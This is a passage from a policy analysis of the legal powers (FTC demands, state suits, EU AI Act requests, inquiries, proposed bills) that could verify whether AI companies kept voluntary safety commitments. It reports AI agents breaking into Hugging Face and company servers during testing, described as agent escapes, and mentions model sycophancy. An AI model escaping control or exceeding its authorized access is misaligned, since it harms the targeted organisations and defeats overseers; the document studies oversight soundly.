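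6. If the court orders the recipient to comply and it still refuses, the judge can hold it in contempt.

The FTC can send a demand to anyone who may have relevant evidence, including a cloud provider or outside evaluator it does not suspect of wrongdoing. The negotiation in the third step resembles bargaining over an access agreement, but a company that breaks off talks with the FTC may have to justify its refusal to a judge.

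A company that receives an FTC demand can withhold legally privileged documents, such as its lawyers' advice about whether a safety review applied. It normally has to list the documents it withheld, with their dates, senders and recipients. That list could be valuable even without the documents, because the FTC may learn from it that a document exists.

Little of this reaches the public. Material that a company produces in response to a demand is exempt from freedom of information requests, and the FTC generally has to keep it confidential. The FTC can still use the material in court and share it with congressional committees and other law enforcement agencies. If the FTC closes an investigation without bringing a case, a journalist checking the same promise may learn nothing from it.

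The FTC can also order companies to answer written questions for a study under Section 6(b) of its founding act, even if it doesn't suspect any of them of a violation. This power is better suited to comparing companies. National Law Review's *Federal Trade Commission Issues New 6(b) Orders* describes orders of 28 October 2026 to nine companies about personalised pricing. Recipients can petition against these orders too, and the FTC can go to court to enforce them. In 2025, FTC staff published summaries of what they had learned from an earlier round. In a similar study, the FTC could ask every company that signed the White House commitments when it finished testing each model and when it released the model.

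### The FTC's demands to OpenAI and Anthropic

The FTC's investigation of the AI industry became public on 30 September 2026. A senior official told Reuters that it covered the whole industry, including Anthropic, OpenAI and METR, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026).

On 14 October the FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reported that each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. Her source said the FTC was looking for possible violations of consumer protection law. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the demands to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

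The request for both marketing materials and internal records suggests that the FTC wants to compare what the companies told customers with what they did, as a deception case requires. Curi does not mention safety frameworks among the documents requested. But records about safeguards could well show whether OpenAI had those required by its Preparedness Framework in place before the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. Representative Casar asked OpenAI about this in August but did not get an answer he considered adequate.

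The FTC may already have useful evidence about older promises. In July 2023, shortly before OpenAI signed the White House commitments, news broke that the FTC had demanded information from the company. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, the FTC asked for, among other things, public statements about the risks of OpenAI's products and the procedures the company used to assess safety before releasing a new model. If OpenAI complied, the FTC has an account of the company's testing procedures from around the time it signed. Outsiders would still need OpenAI's agreement to see that account.

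On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The agency confirmed that people at other AI companies had received similar demands but did not name them, Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. The FTC takes this kind of testimony itself, usually in private, although CBS News had written earlier that it might compel the companies to testify before Congress. By 4 November the agency had announced no testimony dates and no legal action against either company, Infobae reported.

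METR could be an important witness. Curi's source said in October that demands to third-party AI organisations would come later, and the FTC official had already named METR as part of the investigation. OpenAI had limited how much of the agents' reasoning METR could quote in its public report. A private confidentiality agreement does not generally block a lawful demand, so the FTC could probably obtain passages the public never saw.

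This would help the FTC but could make voluntary access harder to get. A company that expects an evaluator's notes to reach a law enforcement agency may let in fewer evaluators, or let them keep less material.

The investigation also has a political side. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, co-chairs the White House task force on AI. Infobae reports that he told Reuters in September that reviews of the logs showed the AI systems following instructions, not acting on their own. He took this firm position on a disputed fact before the FTC had sent its demands for documents.

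Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on the day the FTC demanded its executives' testimony, and warned investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny. Curi thought the demand appeared to confirm the warning. It may have, but people at other companies received demands too, so the confirmed facts do not show that the FTC singled out Anthropic. The share sale creates another legal risk for the company, because US securities law makes it liable for materially false statements in its registration documents. If those documents misdescribe how it follows its safety framework, investors may be able to sue even if customers could not.

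### What the states have demanded

States have their own consumer protection laws, many of which allow fines for a first violation. On 12 June 2026 a coalition of attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI. Engadget's *OpenAI is facing investigation from a group of state attorneys general* summarises the Wall Street Journal's account of New York's copy of the subpoena, which covered advertising, how OpenAI keeps users engaged, health data, young and elderly users, the company's policies and its models' sycophancy (their tendency to flatter and agree with users). OpenAI said it would engage constructively.

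Some of the requested policies could be relevant to the White House commitments, but the subpoena mostly concerned ChatGPT's effects on its users. An investigator should therefore not assume that the states will obtain evidence about tests for biological weapons or the security of model weights.

On 14 October the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (Newsroom America, 2026) and *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) report eight separate suits in eight state courts, though some news reports describe a single joint lawsuit. *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children* (Associated Press, 2026) gives the number as "at least eight states". Florida had already sued in June, which may be why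 some counts reach nine.

The suits accuse OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that endangered children and other vulnerable users. According to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*, the states want fines and court orders to stop misleading claims about its safety, and cite AI cybersecurity incidents as evidence of poor risk management. OpenAI said it had built industry-leading protections for young users, such as parental controls and break reminders.

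These cases could eventually produce more public evidence than the FTC's investigation. If a suit survives OpenAI's early attempts to dismiss it, the state can question witnesses under oath and demand documents, and some of that material may become public, as it did in Musk's lawsuit. But the lawyers will mainly look for evidence about vulnerable users. An internal email about a hurried virus test might never come up, or might appear by chance in an exhibit about something else.

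California's Attorney General has a more direct route. Since January 2026, the state's SB 53 has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and has forbidden materially false or misleading statements about that compliance. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation. The Attorney General therefore does not have to show that breaking the framework deceived a customer. The law does not apply to conduct before 2026, including promises broken in 2023 or 2024.

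### The EU's powers over model developers

The EU AI Act imposes legal duties on developers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. Developers of the most advanced models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The European Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office. The Commission's *Article 91*, *Article 92* and *Article 101* pages set out the main powers as they stood on 27 July 2026.

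| Article | Power or safeguard |
|---|---|
| 91 | The Commission can demand documents and information |
| 92 | It can evaluate a model, with access that may include source code |
| 93 | It can require a company to comply, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| 94 | Companies have procedural rights, normally including a chance to be heard |
| 101 | The Commission can fine a company for breaking the rules or obstructing these powers |

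A request for information under Article 91 must state its legal basis and purpose, what the company has to supply, the deadline, and the possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company's lawyers may reply for it, but the company remains responsible for what they write. It can therefore be fined for a false answer about a test even if it carried out every test it had promised.

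If the answers are not enough to assess compliance, the AI Office can evaluate the model or have independent experts do so. The European Commission set out the detailed rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July. Evaluators can get as much access as the company's own employees have, including to the model weights and the computers that run the model. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators did. By comparison, OpenAI agreed in November to give its outside evaluators only some of the resources its researchers use.

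The fine for a violation can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission has to send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The company's lawyers can see the evidence in the file, but the public cannot.

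The July rules also let the Commission order urgent interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, argued in its *Consultation Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements* (2026) that the draft went beyond the AI Act, which it said grants this power only for AI systems, not for the models inside them. It also complained that companies would have no right to be heard. The Commission kept the power, so a company that receives such an order may well raise the same objections in court.

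The lack of compulsory interviews is a more serious gap for checking past conduct. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, the AI Office can interview people and inspect premises when it investigates certain AI systems, including some that a developer builds on its own model. Its powers over the models themselves cover documents, information and technical access. If an engineer's memory is the only evidence that staff skipped a test, the Commission may not be able to compel an interview.

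### From voluntary offers to binding requests

In May 2026 the Commission still depended on companies' goodwill. OpenAI had offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Commission had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic about its model Mythos without reaching a decision on access. A spokesman avoided saying whether the Commission had asked for access. At the end of July, after both companies had disclosed break-ins by their AI agents, the Commission was still only in talks with them.

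The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August. Mondaq dates the first formal requests for information to 29 August. One set covered safety, security, external evaluations and how companies monitor models already on the market. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the Commission did not name the recipients of the safety requests and left out some developers because it had already been in close contact with them.

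OpenAI and Anthropic had both handed over documents voluntarily. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays an October Euronews report that the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and then sent both companies formal requests. The clearest difference from May is that the Commission could require better answers and threaten a fine when voluntary ones were insufficient.

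*L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*, from the French technology site KultureGeek, says that each company received two requests and that their replies arrived on 24 November. The Commission reportedly asked how many incidents had occurred, whether any had affected European organisations and how the companies had changed their risk assessments.

On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, or possibly in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

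| | May 2026 | After 2 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How the Commission sought information | Meetings and voluntary offers | Binding requests, after voluntary documents fell short |
| What a company risked by refusing | Bad publicity and worse relations | A fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| OpenAI | Offered access to a new model | Reportedly replied to two requests |
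| Anthropic | Had reached no agreement on access to Mythos | Reportedly replied to two requests |

The comparison is limited because the Commission wanted access to models in May, while its requests since August have been for information. No report describes a compulsory evaluation under Article 92. The break-ins also gave both companies new reasons to cooperate, so the law may not fully explain their replies. Outsiders have not seen those replies, so nobody can yet say whether they established facts that METR's voluntary investigation could not.

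The law firm Wilson Sonsini reports that the AI Office still prefers to begin with voluntary "technical compliance dialogues" rather than its formal powers. Companies are likely to take these dialogues more seriously now that a binding request can follow.

### How a safety framework becomes evidence

The Commission enforces the AI Act, not the voluntary promises companies made in 2023 and 2024. If a company promised in its safety framework to run a demanding virus test on every new model, then released a model without running the test, the Commission could not fine it just for breaking the framework. It would ask whether the company had still evaluated the model and dealt with its risks as the Act requires.

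The framework could be strong evidence in that inquiry, because it records what the company thought necessary. The company could answer that it had replaced the virus test with a better one. If the records supported this, the company might have broken its promise without breaking the law. A company can also follow its framework faithfully and still break the law, because the framework is too weak to satisfy the Act. The Commission's inquiry is therefore closer to an adequacy review than to a compliance review, though the Commission can obtain the records that a compliance review would need.

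The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to write and implement a safety framework and to report to the AI Office on their most advanced models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025, while Meta refused. A signatory that ignored its own framework would struggle to use the Code as proof of compliance. Under Article 101, the Commission must also take commitments made in the Code into account when it sets a fine.

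Before the powers took effect, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* argued that the AI Office's early choices would decide whether companies saw the Code as a serious framework or "a voluntary gesture". The requests for information suggest that the office wants companies to take the Code seriously, but it has not yet fined anyone under these powers.

If a company offers to reduce a serious risk during an investigation, the Commission can accept the offer under Article 93 and make it legally binding. The Commission could then reopen the case if the company breaks the commitment. An outside investigator should look for any such published decision, because it may contain a much clearer duty than the company's original framework.

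### What remains out of reach

The EU's powers don't reach many of the older promises, because its duties on these models only began to apply on 2 August 2025. Wilson Sonsini notes that developers generally have until August 2027 to make earlier models comply. The Commission therefore can't penalise OpenAI for rushing its tests of GPT-4o in 2024. The Commission's July rules also set time limits on fines for later violations.

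The FTC can look further back, but it also has deadlines. To win money for customers, it generally has to start a case within three years of the deceptive act, so it is probably too late to win any over a statement from July 2023. It has five years to seek most civil penalties. It has no fixed deadline for seeking an order against future deception, but it has little reason to seek one over a page that a company took down years ago.

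These powers are also harder to enforce against foreign companies. The European Commission has authority over a foreign developer that puts its models on the EU market, and the FTC can act against some foreign conduct that harms Americans. But either may struggle to get records from a company with no staff or assets in its territory, because the company could ignore the demands, especially if it has a lot to hide. This could be a problem with some of the Seoul signatories.

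The hardest legal question is whether compulsory powers cover models that a company never released. OpenAI says the main model in the Hugging Face attack was one of these. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and Constantin reports that lawyers think this exemption puts the incidents outside the Commission's powers.

The Commission could reasonably counter that Article 55 requires developers of the most advanced models to address risks from development as well as from release and use. Bloomberg's sources said that the break-ins could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A small share of the agents in OpenAI's case ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI had already put that model on the European market, it would have a harder time claiming the exemption for those agents. No court has yet decided how far the exemption goes.

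The exemption matters because some of the most important voluntary commitments concern models that a company should never release. A company might promise to stop developing a model that crossed a dangerous threshold, then secretly continue. A deception case would be difficult because no customer would have bought the model, and the company could tell the Commission that it was doing research.

Congressional committees are less constrained by these definitions. They can subpoena records on subjects on which Congress could legislate, without showing that a company deceived its customers or put a model on the market. Hendrix and Jackson (2026), in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, note that Democrats will take control of both chambers, and of their subpoenas, on 3 January 2027. OpenAI could leave Casar's question about its Preparedness Framework unanswered in August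 2026 because he was in the minority. If a committee with the right authority pursues the question next year, it could demand the classification record itself.

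## Which further powers would change the result

Each obstacle described so far could be removed by a particular power, though some powers work only if used early. From January 2027 a congressional committee could order OpenAI to hand over its classification record, but no committee could recover a chat that the company's software had already deleted. Few committees would hold a hearing on a virus test that ran late in 2024.

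### Which power removes which obstacle

| Obstacle | Power that would remove it | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Software deletes records on a schedule | An early preservation order | Anything deleted before the order |
| The company withholds records | A production order to the company | Its lawyers' advice, and records nobody made |
| Nobody can tell what the company left out | Production orders to cloud providers, evaluators and other third parties | Decisions that left no trace outside the company |
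| Former staff decline to talk | An order to testify under oath | Whatever they have honestly forgotten |
| Former staff want to talk, but their contracts forbid it | A law overriding those contracts | People who would rather stay silent |
| Outsiders can't test a technical claim | Entry to premises and access to the model | Models the company has deleted |
| The company gives false or partial answers | Penalties for false answers | Honest mistakes |
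| The company can suppress the findings | A legal right to publish | Secrets that other laws protect |

Timing matters more for a preservation order than for the other powers. If a company deletes its chats after 90 days and releases a model on 1 March, an order on 1 May would save every message since 31 January, including the last month before the launch. An order on 15 June would save only messages since 17 March, and the messages showing what staff knew when they approved the release would be gone. An investigator therefore needs this power before there is much evidence of a breach, which is a good reason to make the order easy to obtain and narrow in scope.

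For many promises, a production order to the company would help more than all the other powers combined. OpenAI's quarterly allocation records would show how much compute its alignment researchers received, which six anonymous sources could not establish. Orders to third parties are mainly useful for checking that the company's records are complete. If an outside evaluator's emails mention a second round of tests and the company produced records of only one, the investigator can ask for the records of the second.

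Overriding confidentiality terms would add little once an investigator can compel testimony, because a person who receives a subpoena can normally answer despite a private confidentiality agreement. The override would help when a former employee is willing to talk to a journalist or an academic, who can't issue subpoenas. Congress created a similar override in the Speak Out Act of 2022, which stops employers from using confidentiality and non-disparagement terms signed before a dispute to silence people about sexual harassment or assault. A comparable law could cover facts about whether a company kept a published safety promise, and it would cost the government almost nothing to run.

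Access to the model matters only when the dispute is technical, not when the question is whether a report came out on time. If a company promised a demanding test and outsiders think the test was too easy, they could run a harder one on the same model. According to The Decoder, METR wanted to go further after the Hugging Face attack and suggested ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. Such tests could help explain why agents broke into a company's servers.

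Penalties change what an investigator can conclude from a refusal to answer, as well as from an answer. When companies have no duty to answer, compliant ones refuse so often that a refusal is weak evidence of a breach. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a legal penalty cut refusals to 30% among companies in breach and 1% among compliant ones. If the chance of a breach was 50% beforehand, a refusal would raise it to 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.005), or about 97%.

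The right to publish is easy to overlook because it doesn't help an investigator gather evidence. Without it, the investigator could, like the FTC, know whether a company kept its promise but be unable to tell the public.

### What no power repairs

A court can punish a company for destroying records and a witness for lying under oath, but it can't restore the records or the witness's memory. A researcher who ran dozens of tests in 2024 may truthfully swear that she can't remember whether a particular run ended before the launch, and a second day of questioning is unlikely to help.

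Vague promises are the hardest to check, even with every power in the table. An investigator could learn exactly what Meta spent on its trust and safety teams and still not know whether it had been "empowering" them. Internal drafts might show what Meta meant by the word, but the public never agreed to that private definition.

OpenAI's allocation records would not have settled in May 2024 whether the company was behind on its compute pledge, because nobody had fixed the schedule. By July 2027, three of the four readings of the pledge will require the same total, so most of that ambiguity will be gone. An order to preserve the records today, followed by an order to produce them in July 2027, would be more useful than either order would have been in 2024.

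### The Horizon inquiry before and after 2021

The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry in the United Kingdom investigated the same events under the same chair, first without compulsory powers and then with them. Horizon was an accounting system built by Fujitsu that the Post Office introduced nationwide in 1999 and 2000. It showed shortfalls that were not real, and the Post Office blamed the sub-postmasters who ran its branches, many of whom were prosecuted.

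The government set up the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry as an independent review in June 2020 and made it a non-statutory inquiry that September. Its chair, the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, at first thought he could achieve a lot without legal powers. In his *Statement from the Chair, 19 May 2021* (2021), he said that the Post Office, Fujitsu and two government bodies had given him substantial assistance. He still asked for powers, because a Court of Appeal judgment that April had opened important lines of enquiry, some of them previously undisclosed.

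The institutions Williams dealt with seemed to be cooperating, and he did not complain of a refusal. He learned from a court that there was more to ask about. An investigator inside an AI company could easily have helpful hosts too, but no court judgment to show what they had failed to ask about.

The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry became statutory on 1 June 2021 and could then require documents and evidence. According to its *Statement of Approach 004*, the inquiry also got a larger team, its own lawyers, a document system and changed terms of reference. People with a significant interest could become "core participants", who could see the documents and, with the chair's permission, have their lawyers question witnesses.

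According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Information sheet for media* (2025), the inquiry held 226 days of hearings and took oral evidence from 298 witnesses. It disclosed 274,604 documents to the core participants. The inquiry took far longer than planned. Ministers had expected a report in summer 2021, the converted inquiry aimed for autumn 2022, and the first volume came out on 8 July 2025.

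The extra staff and time would have produced some of the additional evidence without the powers. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that most witnesses at statutory inquiries attend voluntarily, and that the chair can compel those who refuse. Some presumably agree because they know they could be compelled, but nobody can say how many.

The events of July 2023 are a closer test of the powers themselves. Until then the inquiry had mostly sent the Post Office written requests under its Rule 9, which carry no penalty. The Post Office had searched its archive badly, using inadequate search terms, failing to consider related documents together and mishandling the removal of duplicates. One set of documents should have been produced in response to a request of 15 June 2022. Williams (2023) recounts in *Statement by Sir Wyn Williams following Disclosure Hearing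 on 5 September 2023* that the inquiry received it on 30 May 2023, eleven days after the Post Office had given the same documents to a member of the public who had made a freedom of information request.

On 11 July 2023 Williams, the chair of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, postponed two weeks of witness hearings. Three days later he announced that every future request to the Post Office would be a notice under section 21 of the Inquiries Act 2005. Failing to comply without a reasonable excuse is a crime punishable by up to 51 weeks in prison. The inquiry's *Further Directions in relation to late disclosure from Post Office Limited* (2023) explains that a recipient can claim that it is unable to comply or that the demand is unreasonable, and that the chair must weigh this claim against the public interest in the information. The chair can also ask the High Court to enforce a notice.

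Many sub-postmasters believed the Post Office was obstructing the inquiry on purpose. Williams kept an open mind but thought he had to guard against the possibility.

The threat of prison did not fix the Post Office's searches for documents. In November 2023 the inquiry had to postpone the evidence of Gareth Jenkins, a former Fujitsu engineer, because the Post Office had again produced documents late. The Post Office says that it collated more than 176 million documents and had disclosed almost half a million by December 2024, or less than 0.3% of them. When so small a share is disclosed, the value of a production order depends on the quality of the search. Williams also called the people responsible for the searches to public hearings to explain, under questioning, how the searches had gone wrong, and this was probably as useful as the notices. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Sir Wyn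 Williams to hold further hearing on Post Office disclosure issues* describes an "unappealing wrangle" between an accounting firm and a law firm over which was to blame for the duplicates.

The inquiry also could not compel witnesses who were abroad. Jane MacLeod, the Post Office's general counsel from 2015 to 2019, gave it a written statement but refused to answer questions in person or by video link. The Law Gazette reported that she was believed to be living in Australia and that Williams would take no further action to make her appear. AI researchers often move between countries, so an investigator with British or American subpoena powers would probably be unable to question some of them.

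Even so, lawyers for the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry questioned former executives in public with the executives' own emails on the screen. The Daniel Morgan panel, which had no compulsory powers, could not question witnesses this way in its eight years. Counsel to the Post Office inquiry called documents from the time its "lifeblood" because it could use them to test what witnesses said (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, 2024).

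The terms of reference also asked whether the Post Office had properly delivered commitments it made in a legal settlement, which is much like asking whether an AI company kept a safety promise. The inquiry used powers it gained in 2021 to investigate events going back to 1999. A legislature can let investigators ask what a company did before they had such powers, though it would usually be unfair to punish the company for breaking a duty that did not exist at the time.

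### Inspectors general

US inspectors general investigate the federal departments they belong to. Nearly all of them can subpoena documents from outside the government. A department can discipline current staff who refuse to answer an inspector general's questions, but not former staff. In 2009 Congress let the Defense Department's inspector general subpoena testimony from witnesses who are not federal employees, including former staff. The inspector general has to notify the Attorney General seven days before issuing such a subpoena and needs a court to enforce it. The Justice Department's inspector general has no equivalent power, so an official there can resign and decline to be interviewed.

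Witnesses have refused to talk to the Justice Department's inspector general in important cases. When the inspector general examined the 2018 policy that separated migrant children from their parents, former Attorney General Jeff Sessions declined an interview. The office still published a critical report in January 2021, using documents and other people's testimony. In its December 2019 report on the FBI's investigation of the Trump campaign, the office said that two witnesses outside the department had refused to talk and that it could not compel them. It had interviewed more than 100 others and read more than a million documents.

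That report identified 17 significant errors and omissions in the FBI's applications to wiretap a former campaign adviser, most of which investigators could establish by comparing the applications with the FBI's own files. It was far less conclusive about why agents had made them. Investigators of an AI company would probably also find it easier to establish what staff did than what they knew or intended. Documents can show that staff finished a test late, but testimony is more helpful for establishing whether a manager knew.

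The Defense office's power has limits. In April 2020 it reported that it could not definitively determine how far the White House had influenced a large cloud computing contract. Pentagon lawyers had told witnesses not to answer questions about their communications with the White House, citing presidential privilege. AI companies can't claim presidential privilege, but they can claim attorney-client privilege over legal advice.

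The two offices investigate different departments, so comparing their reports can't establish how much difference the subpoena power makes. Its main effect may not appear in the reports at all, because former officials who know they can be subpoenaed have less reason to refuse a voluntary request.

### The accident-investigation model

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and serious accidents in other kinds of transport. It can subpoena documents and witnesses, enter the accident site, and examine wreckage and records, but it can't regulate or fine anyone. It publishes the facts, a probable cause and recommendations, and the Transportation Department must reply within 90 days to recommendations addressed to it.

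The airline and the aircraft manufacturer normally take part in the investigation as "parties" because the board needs their engineers. They can't send lawyers or insurers, and the board can remove a party that breaks its rules. The parties see the evidence and can propose findings, but the board writes the conclusions.

Federal law bars the use of any part of a board report in a lawsuit for damages over the accident. A family suing an airline can't show jurors the page on which the board blamed the crew. The family can still use the measurements and maintenance records in the investigators' factual reports, which the board's regulations treat differently. The bar doesn't cover criminal cases. The rule encourages a company to help explain an accident without fearing that the board's opinion will decide the damages, and it leaves the facts available to everyone.

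The same design would suit a compliance review well, since the facts are usually dates and documents. A report could state that a test ended on 20 June, and customers who believed they had been deceived could use the underlying log to prove that date in court. They would have to make their own argument that the late test broke the promise.

The main difficulty is what would trigger an investigation. A crash makes it obvious that there is something to investigate, but a company can break a safety promise without any accident. An AI board modelled on the NTSB would have investigated the attack on Hugging Face but would have had no reason to look at OpenAI's compute pledge.

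### Federal bills

Members of Congress proposed two such boards in 2026. ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* describes Senator Ed Markey's bill for an independent five-member board with subpoena power and a duty to publish its findings. SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks* adds that the board could subpoena witnesses and that AI companies currently investigate most of these breaches themselves.

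Representatives Morgan Luttrell and Ritchie Torres introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act on 18 November. The bill would create a board inside the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The board would need a majority vote to open an investigation. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* reports that nobody would face liability based on its findings. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* mentions rules on access to information, but no subpoena power. If the board has none, it would resemble METR, except that it would be part of the government.

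Two other bills would put duties on developers. The FRONTIER Act would create an under secretary of commerce who could license independent organisations to assess AI companies' practices, with civil or criminal penalties for companies that don't comply, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to report incidents and, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026), preserve forensic records of them.

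| Bill | What it would add | Why it could miss an old promise |
|---|---|---|
| Markey's board | Subpoenas and public reports | It covers cyber incidents, near misses and weaknesses |
| ROOT CAUSE Act | A permanent investigating body | It covers major cyber incidents, and may lack subpoenas |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed outside assessors, with penalties behind them | It sets duties for the future |
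| AI Kill Switch Act | Preserved records and reports within 15 days | It excludes incidents during structured testing |

The exclusion in the last row could be serious. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face attack began during a test of a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have covered the incident that prompted it. Companies also get most of their evidence about dangerous behaviour from testing.

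None of these bills had become law by early December 2026, and any that Congress doesn't pass before 3 January will have to start again. Representative Lori Trahan, one of the FRONTIER Act's two main sponsors, was rewriting it for the new Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that her version would expand incident reporting and add audits of how companies use AI systems to build new models.

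### State laws and earlier conduct

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, but it does not require an outside audit. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days of discovering them, and those reports are exempt from public records requests. The Attorney General can already issue subpoenas under California's general investigation laws, so from 2026 the state has reasonable powers to check whether a developer follows its framework, while a private investigator gains little beyond the published documents.

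Two other Californian proposals concern the people who check AI companies' work. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have had the Attorney General approve private organisations to certify AI models, and given developers of certified models some protection from lawsuits. The 2025 text of Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 provided for a state register of AI auditors, with rules on their conduct and independence. Better auditors would be welcome, particularly as the White House Accord sets no qualifications for them. But a register would not compel a company to hire an auditor, or a former employee to talk to one.

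New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to keep detailed records of their safety tests for as long as they offered a model, plus five years. This would have removed one of the most common obstacles to checking an old promise. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the law much closer to California's, so an investigator should check the amended text before relying on the retention rule.

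Illinois went further with SB 315, which requires independent audits from 2028. But those audits will check duties that did not exist when OpenAI tested GPT-4o. Courts generally assume that a new law does not punish earlier conduct unless the legislature clearly says so, and none of these laws was written to enforce the promises companies made in 2023 and 2024.

California's SB 53 might help indirectly with older commitments because it bans false statements. If a company falsely claimed in 2027 that it had completed every promised virus test in 2024, the state's Attorney General might be able to treat the new claim as a violation. This gives investigators a reason to ask companies now, in writing, about their past conduct.

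Congress could also replace the state rules. According to Trahan's office, the FRONTIER Act would have "federalized" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). An outline Trahan released in November would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal one. Illinois's 2028 audits may depend on which version passes.

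### Whether compulsion makes people less candid

METR learned a great deal from OpenAI's researchers partly because they were willing to explain what they had found. If every conversation could be subpoenaed, a company's lawyers would want to attend, and some evaluators would be refused access. Staff would also write less down, so a country that gained the power to demand records could find that companies had stopped creating the useful ones. The FTC's interest in METR makes this a real concern.

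Promising not to use witnesses' answers to prosecute them can make them more willing to testify. The inquiry into the Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72 people in London in 2017, had full compulsory powers. But in January 2020, witnesses from companies that had worked on the building warned that they might refuse to answer questions that could incriminate them. The hearings went ahead after the Attorney General promised not to use a witness's oral evidence to prosecute that witness. Prosecutors could still use documents and other people's evidence.

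US aviation protects people who report problems without being ordered to. Pilots can report their own mistakes in confidence to a system run by NASA, and the Federal Aviation Administration does not use the reports to punish them, unless they involve accidents or crimes. It also generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. Markey's bill would set up a similar anonymous system for near misses in cybersecurity.

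Witnesses don't always need protection to testify. Williams declined to seek a promise like Grenfell's for Gareth Jenkins, who was under police investigation, and Jenkins still gave evidence for four days in June 2024. But Jenkins had years of public accusations to answer, so his case is a poor guide to how an unknown researcher would act.

These protections would work better for individuals than for companies. An engineer fears being sued, dismissed or blacklisted, and the law can reduce all of those risks. A company that broke a promise mainly fears that customers and politicians will find out, and an investigation that protected it from that would be pointless. The rule that keeps NTSB reports out of damages suits would therefore encourage less candour here than it does after a plane crash.

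The objection is strongest for evaluators, who depend on companies' goodwill for all their other work. A law could require investigators to ask the company first and go to its evaluator only for records that the company can't or won't produce. The objection is weaker for the companies themselves, because a company that broke its promise was never likely to volunteer the proof, and one that kept it can safely be frank under either system. The chair of an inquiry without powers said the Post Office had given it substantial assistance, but two years later he called the Post Office's disclosure "grossly unsatisfactory".

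### What a contract can do without a statute

Companies could accept many of these powers voluntarily by writing them into the commitment. A public promise is hard to enforce largely because nobody in particular can sue over it. If the company also signs a contract with a university, an evaluator or a major customer, that organisation can sue if the company breaks it. The company would also need the organisation's consent to loosen the terms, so it could no longer cancel a pledge by editing its website.

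A clause might read:

> For each model covered by this commitment, we will keep the test logs, release approvals and related messages until five years after we withdraw the model. Each year the auditor may select any of these records and publish whether we kept the commitment. Current and former staff may speak privately to the auditor about the commitment, whatever other agreements they have signed with us, and we will pay former staff for their time.

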